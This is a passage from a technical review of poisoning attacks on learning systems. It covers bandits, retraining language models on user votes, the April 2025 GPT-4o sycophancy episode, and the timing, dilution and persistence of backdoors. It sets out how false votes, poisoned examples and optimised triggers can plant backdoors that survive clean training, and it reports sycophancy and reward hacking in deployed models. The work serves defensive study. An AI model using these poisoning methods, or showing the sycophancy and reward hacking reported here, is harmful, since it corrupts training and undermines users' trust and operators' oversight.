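The attack was tested in a simulated grid of 11 by 11 squares. The learner could move up, right, down or left, or stay still, and moving right had the highest average reward, at 0.8. The attacker's target policy was to always move down, which earned only 0.2. Under attack, the learner switched from mostly moving right to mostly moving down, and the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of actions.

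The attack was small only in comparison with the whole training run. Under the Bradley–Terry model, honest people would prefer moving right to moving down, the reference action, about 65% of the time. The attacker has to reduce this to 45%, so they must change at least a fifth of the answers about moving right.

### How much the preference defence tolerates

For the defence, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers about any one sequence and that the learner knows this limit. The learner raises the observed share of wins, ō, to

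ō + γ(1 − ō), with γ = C/(C + m)

This encourages the learner to try options that an attacker may have made look bad. For example, if C = 10 and m = 100, a share of 50% becomes about 55%. If no attack is possible, C is zero and the method is the same as the original.

The guarantee requires a very large m. Among other conditions, m must be at least

32C √d_R / (α ε₀)

where ε₀ is the required precision of the reward estimates. In the simulated world, d_R is 605, α is 0.196 and ε₀ is 0.0025. The attacker may then change at most about 6 answers in every 10 million.

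The defence test used an attacker at this limit. With the same settings, Yang and colleagues' formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each combination of square and action, about 5 million of them false. The protected learner chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million cases, the same as an unprotected learner without an attack. This is weak evidence for the defence, because such a small share of false answers would hardly have changed the estimates even without it. Yang and colleagues did not report how an unprotected learner performed against the same attacker.

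### Which assumptions carry over to language models

Some of these assumptions fit language models that learn from user ratings. People rate only the answers the model gives, so if training makes a poorly rated kind of answer rarer, fewer honest users will see it and be able to correct the rating. Like the strong attacker, users see an answer before rating it, and they usually have only a few ratings to choose from.

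The assumption that an attacker can intercept feedback applies less well to ordinary users. The attackers in the work of Jun and Yang can change other people's feedback, but an ordinary user can only add ratings. If an attacker supplies a random share of the ratings for options A and B in the example, giving A zeros and B ones, that share must exceed 23% for each option to make B look better.

The guarantees also rely on a simple description of the options. With 1,000 features and 100 false ratings, dC is already 100,000, and a language model has far more than 1,000 parameters. The preference defence repeats the same comparison many times, but chatbot users rarely compare the same two answers. A neural network also applies what it learns from one rating to other answers, which could spread the effect of a false rating or let honest ratings of other answers correct it.

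*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows one reason the theory is hard to extend to neural networks. In the paper's simple model, reversing a preference changes the gradient by a fixed amount that an attacker can calculate in advance. In a neural network, the change generally depends on the current parameters, so reversing the same preference can have different effects at different stages of training.

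Corrupting the estimated rewards may also not be enough to change the final model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, corrupted a language model's reward model, which predicts human ratings, by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations. The attack needed a higher share to survive the reinforcement learning that followed, and they considered that share likely to be impractical. They planted a hidden trigger in a fixed dataset, so their experiment does not show how much false feedback an attacker would need if the model kept collecting new ratings.

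Feedback on language models often arrives late and in batches, while the basic bandit model updates after every choice. A delay can help an attacker, because the system may keep acting on false ratings until the honest ones that contradict them arrive. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (2026) addresses delays and false preferences together, but only for linear rewards.

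## 2025 to 2026: Language models trained on users' ratings

In a basic bandit model, a false reward can change the learner's next choice. Companies that train language models on user feedback put several stages between a rating and the model's weights, and each stage affects how a false rating can change the model.

### From a rating to the model's weights

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta repeatedly retrained the language model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, each round went roughly like this:

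1. Meta logged conversations and what users did after each answer, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing to chat.
2. Filters removed private and unsafe material. Meta then thinned out similar prompts and limited each character to 3% of the conversations.
3. Trained annotators compared pairs of answers and rewrote poor ones.
4. Meta trained some reward models to predict the annotators' preferences and others to predict users' reactions.
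5. Language models wrote several answers to each logged prompt. Meta kept the highest-scoring answers and trained the chat model to imitate them.
6. Reinforcement learning then pushed the chat model towards answers with higher predicted rewards.
7. Meta tested the new model offline and in a week-long A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users got the new model and others the current one.
8. After release, conversations with the new model supplied data for the next round.

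Nie and colleagues thinned out similar prompts to reduce redundancy, but doing so could also remove many copies of a repetitive attack. The limit per character would restrict an attacker who votes on one character's answers, but not one who spreads votes over many characters. A cap per user would address the second attacker more directly.

Meta has also used ratings as a direct training goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how likely users of the Meta AI chatbot were to give an answer a "Love", a heart reaction. During reinforcement learning, this prediction counted alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The predictions were good on average, with a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Loves across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

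Only about 0.1% of messages receive a Love, so Han and colleagues built a training set of one million examples in which Loves made up 10%. If each Love appeared once, they would have needed about 100 million messages to collect 100,000 Loves. An attacker who added 1,000 false Loves would then supply about 1% of the positive examples with only 0.001% of the messages. When few honest users rate anything, a small group of attackers can supply a much larger share of the ratings than of the traffic.

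Han and colleagues tried to filter out examples that rewarded unsafe answers, but this helped little. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety score to counteract them. That score may catch a harmful answer with many false Loves, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to penalise a false claim that sounds harmless.

### How often products retrain

Cursor retrains its coding models much more often. Its Tab model suggests edits while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

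0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The same formula gives the share of responses an attacker would have to supply to lift the apparent acceptance rate of a certain kind of suggestion above 25%. By this report's own calculation, an attacker who always accepts such suggestions would need to supply just over 6% of responses if honest users accept them 20% of the time, and about 24% if honest users accept them 1% of the time.

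Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. At an average rate, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time. An attacker could supply several per cent of the data only for a rare kind of suggestion.

Jackson and colleagues write that each five-hour cycle for Cursor's Composer model uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, and that Cursor tests the new version for regressions before release. Short cycles make reinforcement learning more reliable because they keep the training data close to what the current model produces. Short cycles would also let an adaptive attacker see the effect of one batch of false feedback before sending the next.

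Other operators release new versions less often:

| Product | User feedback in training | Update interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Jain |
| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | Responses to the model's work | As little as 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| Meta's AI characters, August 2024 to April 2025 | Thumbs-ups and continued chats, with annotators' preferences as the main reward | Eight versions in about nine months | Nie and colleagues |
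| GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, May 2024 to May 2025 | Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, among other rewards | Five major updates in about a year | OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) |

Some systems learn from what users write instead of how they vote. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that waits until a programmer has finished editing a passage, then takes the final code as the answer the model should have given. A second language model trims this code, and automatic checks remove poor examples. Users accepted 35.7% of suggestions, up from 25.7%. This design would give an attacker more control over content than voting does, because the user's own text becomes the training target.

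### Honest ratings that teach the wrong lesson

Ratings can mislead a model even when nobody lies. Han and colleagues compared three versions of their chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted Love had during training:

| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Loves from users | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

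Users often give a Love at the end of a friendly conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the middle version. The repeated goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

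Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions, including thumbs-ups, are unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a useful clarifying question, so the reward model scores long answers above questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the answer. It may also credit the latest answer for a user's satisfaction with earlier ones.

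They also cite the failure of their twelfth version. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7% of the time on internal traffic. In the A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimising an imperfect reward model. They now aim to keep such win rates below 65%, and use predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers for the imitation stage. False thumbs-ups could still affect which answers the chat model imitates, but reinforcement learning no longer optimises for thumbs-ups directly.

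Sincere approval from users can also reward harmful answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices determine which outputs the next model learns from, those choices act as an implicit reward that developers may find difficult to control.

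### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, and that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

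OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. They weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

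A new reward can change a model's behaviour suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.7. If the thumbs-up score has weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.3w and 0.8 + 0.7w. The frank answer scores higher when w is below 0.5, and the flattering one scores higher when w is above 0.5. An operator can therefore reverse the ranking by changing w, even if every rating is honest.

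OpenAI tested the update before release, and most results looked good. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, among other things, so they could partly reproduce the bias from training on such ratings. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. Tests like these can catch a broad change in tone, but they might miss an attack that changes only the answers on one obscure subject.

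### Two ways to train directly on votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with that narrower aim. The attacker is an ordinary user who writes prompts and votes on the answers, but cannot write the answers or alter other users' feedback. The operator periodically trains the language model on everyone's votes, without a separate reward model.

Hillel and colleagues tested two training methods. Both compare the current model with a fixed reference copy, normally the model as it was before this round of training:

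r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference copy. At the start, r is zero, and it rises when training makes the answer more likely.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a single vote on each answer. With f = 1 for an upvote and f = −1 for a downvote, its loss is

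1 − σ( f β [ r(x, y) − z₀ ] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The term z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The constant β controls how strongly the method limits that movement. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

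Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Its loss is

−log σ( β [ r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ] )

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' values of r. Suppose training lowers the probability of the preferred answer from 1% to 0.5% and that of the rejected answer from 50% to 5%. The values of r are then −0.69 and −2.30, so the difference rises from 0 to 1.61 and the loss falls, even though the model gives the preferred answer half as often.

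### Why a vote on two possible answers moves the model

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' paper writes prompts that lead the model to give a true answer about half the time and a false one the other half, then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the true one. The attacker would have nothing to upvote if the model almost never gave the false answer, and an upvote would change little if the model almost always gave it.

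The following calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why an even split works best. Let p be the probability of the false answer, and let one parameter control its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). At the start of KTO training, an upvote for the false answer pushes this parameter up in proportion to 1 − p. A downvote for the true answer pushes it up in proportion to p. The user sees the false answer with probability p and the true one with probability 1 − p, so the average push per vote is proportional to

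p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.50 when p is 50%, 0.18 when p is 10% and 0.02 when p is 1%. Each vote is therefore about 25 times as effective when the model gives the false answer half the time as when it does so 1% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues checked that models would produce such a split. GPT‑5, which they did not train on any votes, gave the false answer in 43% of trials. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gave it in 47%, and Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model used for the main results, gave it in 68%.

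The attack also depends on generalisation, because the votes are on answers to unusual prompts, while the attacker wants to change answers to ordinary questions. In the stronger version, the prompt also contains the ordinary question, which helps the model learn to link that question with the false answer.

### Large effects in multiple-choice tests

In the standard experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from a public preference dataset and represented feedback from honest users. The researchers simulated the logs by assembling the prompts, answers and votes themselves.

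They first tried to teach the model about animals that do not exist. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in 51% after training with KTO, or 65% if the attack prompts had included the ordinary question. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning changed little, so an operator who watched only that test would have missed the attack.

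The attack raised the rate at which the model accepted false financial news from 34% to 81%. When 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 clean ones, the rate still reached 73%, an increase of 39 percentage points from before the attack.

The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data, a pattern other researchers have reported for other kinds of training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while clean examples on other subjects do little to cancel their effect. In the one-parameter spam filter, by contrast, every honest report corrects the same parameter that the false report changed.

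The training procedure may also contribute. In the multiple-choice experiments, the model went through the dataset once, in batches of about 33 examples. Adding clean examples therefore adds updates but does not reduce the combined weight of the poisoned ones. One hundred poisoned examples carry the weight of about three batches whether the dataset has 2,000 examples or 10,000. If an operator instead trains on a random sample of fixed size, the sample includes fewer poisoned examples as honest traffic grows.

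### Much smaller effects in open-ended answers

The attack on facts mostly failed when Hillel and colleagues asked open questions without offering possible answers. They tried datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned. In every combination, the model went back to its original answers about the fictional animals and the financial news. The largest attack used 2,000 poisoned examples, 20 times as many as in the diluted multiple-choice test.

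In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, false answers appeared in 16% of responses. Hillel and colleagues take this as a sign that enough false votes could override the model's earlier knowledge. The test is weak evidence of a threat from one ordinary user, who would be unlikely to supply half of all feedback.

The two kinds of test can disagree because multiple choice compares the two answers directly. For example, a model might originally give the true sentence once in 2,000 open-ended responses and the false one once in 100,000, with the rest spread over other wordings. If training raises the false sentence to once in 1,000, the model's preference for it over the true one rises from 2% to 67%, even though the false sentence still appears in only 0.1% of open-ended responses.

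The limits on what an ordinary user can do appear to reduce the attack's effect considerably. When the researchers put false answers to ordinary questions directly into the training data, also at a 10% share, the model repeated the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and 93% of open-ended answers. KTO can therefore teach the false facts, but the effect of votes on specially written prompts appears to carry over poorly to open questions.

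Insecure code was an exception. After the standard attack, the model chose code that skips a security check in 53% of multiple-choice tests and wrote such code in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between behaviors it already knows than to replace a fact with an invented one.

The attack on fictional facts also worked with DPO, but it was much weaker in the multiple-choice tests than with KTO. After training on the same data, Hillel and colleagues report 11% in those tests and 5% in open-ended answers. They do not make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. They call the effects comparable to those of KTO, but on either reading the multiple-choice figure is far below KTO's 51% and 65%.

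*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap in a different attack, which poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs to make a model express negative views about AI. The model learned to rank the poisoned answers higher, but this only partly carried over to the answers it wrote. This may be because DPO rewards a larger difference between the probabilities of the two answers and does not directly make the preferred one more likely, as in the numerical example above.

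### What repeated training could change

Each experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* used a single round of training on a fixed dataset, with 7-billion-parameter models. The experiments therefore did not test when an attacker should vote, or whether a planted answer would survive the next update. If a first round made the model give the false answer to an ordinary question even occasionally, the attacker could vote on that question directly in the second round. By the formula 2p(1 − p), each vote would have more effect as p rises towards 50%. Honest users who see the false answer could also vote against it.

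Experiments with repeated rounds exist, but they don't include an attacker. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters work on 30 simulated tasks a day and retrained the models every night. A separate model used the simulated users' reactions to select which attempts the main model should learn from.

In an online-shopping test, one version of this judge counted polite thanks as approval even when the attempt had failed. Three of five runs collapsed after the main model learned from such failures on the first night. With a stricter judge that ignored unclear reactions, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but performance then declined. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their training examples tended to perform worse at the end (rank correlation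 −0.81).

Interpreting users' reactions more accurately did not help when users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service test, the judge understood the customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the model for. Early mistakes can compound in such a loop because the model's own attempts become the next day's training examples, so a model that has learned to fail produces fewer successes to learn from.

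## 2025 to 2026: Whether order, dilution and later clean training change the effect

The experiments on user votes did not test timing. Researchers have measured the effect of timing in large models mainly with another kind of poisoning, in which the attacker supplies whole training texts. Most of these attacks plant backdoors, which take effect when a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the prompt. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Honest data rarely contain the trigger, so they seldom contradict a backdoor directly. They would probably contradict a false rating of a common kind of answer more often.

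### How many poisoned texts an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested backdoors in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

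The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

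Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes in the same range. According to the formulas they fitted to these results, an attacker facing a hundred times more data would need only about three extra poisoned examples for Llama and five for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

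The number of poisoned samples an attack needs is nearly constant only while the training settings stay the same. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared 36 pairs of poisoned models that differed in learning rate. All 16 successful attacks were on models trained at the higher rate.

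The pretraining result is also weak evidence of how long one document's effect lasts, because the poisoned documents were spread throughout the data and some usually arrived near the end of training.

### Early, late or spread out

In one of two kinds of placement test, Souly and colleagues took copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches, and trained each on poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. The backdoor took hold after about four batches in every copy, so the model was about as easy to poison late in pretraining as early. But they measured success immediately after the poisoning, whereas an attacker with a deadline objective cares about how much of the effect remains at the end.

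The tests on Llama come closer to that question. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, at the end, or mixed throughout, and compared the finished models:

| Position of the poisoned examples | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| Mixed throughout | Most effective | Most effective |
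| End | Similar to mixing with 100 or more examples | Ineffective |

In the simple forgetting model, each later update erases part of a false report's effect. The model correctly predicts that, at a constant learning rate, placing false reports late has more effect than placing them early. It also predicts that placing them at the end has more effect than mixing them throughout the training data, but this did not happen.

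The number of updates may be one reason. Each poisoned example came with a clean one, a harmful request without the trigger that the model should refuse. Twenty such pairs fill little more than one batch of 32, so placing them all at the end produces only one or two updates, while mixing spreads them over many. Souly and colleagues saw a related pattern in Pythia, where an attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

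Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, a difference that the number of updates cannot explain. Souly and colleagues infer that the clean training in between made the backdoor harder to learn. This is supported by their finding that an attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. They have no good explanation for the effect. The forgetting model cannot produce this effect, because in that model a false report moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, however much training came before.

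### Why the end is a bad place when the learning rate falls

Late placement fails under a falling learning rate because the last updates are too small to change the model much. Research on ordinary data shows the same effect. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished language models on each batch from their own training. A low loss on a batch suggests that the model has retained it well.

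They then trained ten 610-million-parameter models for each of several learning-rate schedules. Each model received the same amount of data rich in computer code, but in a different tenth of its training. The best place to insert this data was always where the retention measure had been best. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its maximum after 70% of the training, the best place was before the drop. When the rate fell steadily to zero, retention was best slightly before the end.

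Their formula for the weight of each update in the final model has the same form as the forgetting calculation. For AdamW, a standard optimiser, the weight of update i is

c(i) = η(i) λ × the product of (1 − η(j) λ) over all later updates j

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. These weights alone did not fit the measurements, because early data had less influence than the formula implies. Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to changes in the loss surface, which make an early update less useful to the final model, and added a factor that reduces the influence of early training.

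The one-parameter spam filter can illustrate how the learning rate changes the best time to attack, though this calculation comes from neither paper. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 1,000 reports. A false report then shifts the final estimate most, by 0.006, if it arrives about 100 reports before the end. Ten reports before the end, it shifts the estimate by only 0.001. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the last report would have shifted the estimate by 0.1.

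People who supply feedback to a model trained in rounds usually cannot choose where their data appears within a round. If the operator shuffles the data, an attacker can choose only the round. Shuffling does not weaken the attack, since mixing poisoned data with clean data was the most effective placement in Souly and colleagues' tests.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

In the Llama experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The decline was slower in Pythia, which Souly and colleagues trained on five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then on clean data for the rest of the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so the decline slowed as training continued.

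The forgetting model predicts exponential decay, in which each update removes the same fraction of what remains. In a model with many parameters, decay can be uneven because later data correct some directions in parameter space faster than others. Suppose each clean update removes 10% of what remains of one half of a planted shift, but only 0.1% of what remains of the other half. Then 55% of the shift remains after 20 updates, 45% after 100, and 18% after 1,000. An operator who extrapolated exponential decay from the first 20 updates would expect almost nothing to remain after 1,000.

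A backdoor's success rate immediately after poisoning is also a poor guide to how well it will persist. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor in Pythia using different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, then trained the models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rates all started near 100% but fell by different amounts. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, they drew no general rule.

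Early poisoning can be harder to notice, an advantage that the forgetting model leaves out. Right after the attack, Pythia sometimes switched to German when given a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Later clean training quickly removed these mistaken responses, while the backdoor faded slowly.

Training that contradicts the planted behaviour weakens it much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 250 updates on similar data reduced it almost to zero.

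### Why some planted behaviours persist

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, describe an attack that survived later clean training almost intact. The attacker altered the chains of thought, the written reasoning a model learns to produce before its answer, in ten of 1,000 training examples, but left every question and final answer correct. In the main test, the altered reasoning was about chemistry problems and mentioned a fictional textbook favourably. The trained 14-billion-parameter model recommended this book in about 79% of its answers to questions about chemistry study materials, but never on other subjects.

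After three more epochs, or passes, through a clean dataset of the same size, the success rate fell from 81% to 80%. When the new data were mixed with the original poisoned dataset, the rate was 83%. A 3-billion-parameter version was trained with DPO, the preference method described earlier, on 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning. After two epochs, its rate fell from 60% to 51%. Its score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%, so the lower rate may reflect general damage more than a targeted correction.

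This result is consistent with the fading in Llama. Three epochs of 1,000 examples are far less training than 100,000 examples, and reasoning problems on other subjects do little to train the model out of recommending a chemistry book.

The approximation used to explain accumulative poisoning also helps here, where v is the gradient of the loss on the attacker's examples and u is the gradient on a clean batch. If the clean data contradict the planted behaviour, v·u is negative and the update weakens the behaviour. If the clean data are unrelated to it, v·u is close to zero and the behaviour remains. If v·u is positive, clean training strengthens the behaviour.

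In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker can exploit the positive case. Their attacker trains the model before release and chooses a trigger for which the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. They measured similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). An ordinary backdoor had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task. The optimised backdoor had a similarity of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

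The ordinary backdoor weakened even though its similarity was slightly positive, so the one-step approximation is only a rough guide. Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the model's last layer, and gradients change during training. They also found that fine-tuning methods designed to prevent forgetting can help preserve a backdoor. This attacker chooses the trigger and the training examples, and so has far more control than someone who supplies only ratings.

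The learning rate of the later training also matters. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a backdoor in a model that reasons without writing out its steps still worked at least 99% of the time after 25 epochs of clean training at two low learning rates. At a higher rate, its success fell to 33% without weight decay, 69% with a little and 0% with more. The effect of the learning rate is consistent with the forgetting model, but weight decay showed no simple effect.

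Evidence is mixed on whether larger models retain more of an attack's effect after further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted a preference for one named entity over another in pretraining data. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. However, Souly and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors added after pretraining were more likely to survive in larger models.

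Later training can even bring out a harmful behaviour that was planted by poisoning but absent when the model was released. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the behaviour appeared in 72% of tests on an undefended model after a user fine-tuned it for 3,000 steps. It also remained highly active throughout a sequence of three fine-tuning tasks.

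### When clean data makes the poison work

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding clean data to poisoned data can make a failed attack succeed. One would expect the clean data to weaken an attack or, as Souly and colleagues found, leave it almost unchanged.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

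The extra training steps do not explain this. Training for just as long on only the 5,000 poisoned lists produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none were poisoned.

The effect also appeared in experiments that did not depend on hidden signals in number lists:

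| Test | Poisoned data alone | With matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona after learning outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers after learning to cheat on tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| An image classifier reads digits with a white patch as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the cheating test, every training set had 970 examples, so the more harmful mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the purely poisoned set.

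Clean data have this effect when they resemble the poisoned data but lack both the trigger and the unwanted trait. In the German experiment, the rate was 0% when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. Removing the users' names from all examples also eliminated the effect, because nothing then distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task, such as continuing a list, and a trigger, such as the name Michael, so the poisoned data alone do not show which of the two goes with speaking German. Regularisation favours the explanation that needs the smaller change in parameters, which in their model is the task. The student therefore links German to number lists and does not speak it in ordinary conversation. Clean lists in which nobody speaks German rule out that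 link and leave the name as the explanation.

In this model, the share of the trait that appears in conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c) )

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match. The constants a and c describe how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

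| Poisoned examples | Matching clean examples | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

When there are many matching clean examples, the last term is close to zero and L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. This would fit the near-constant counts in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, where every poisoned request was paired with a matching refusal example without the trigger. Neither group tested this connection.

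The formula does not explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. It also does not account for the optimiser, although the German effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. Finally, it does not cover very small poison shares, where adding clean data weakened the attack again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example.

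An operator who tests a suspicious batch of feedback by training a trial copy of the model on that batch alone may find nothing, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor if combined with honest feedback on similar requests. Clarke and colleagues used written examples, not votes, and mixed clean and poisoned data in the same training run. Their results therefore do not show whether clean feedback that arrives in a later round would strengthen an earlier attack in the same way.

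### Poison that keeps arriving

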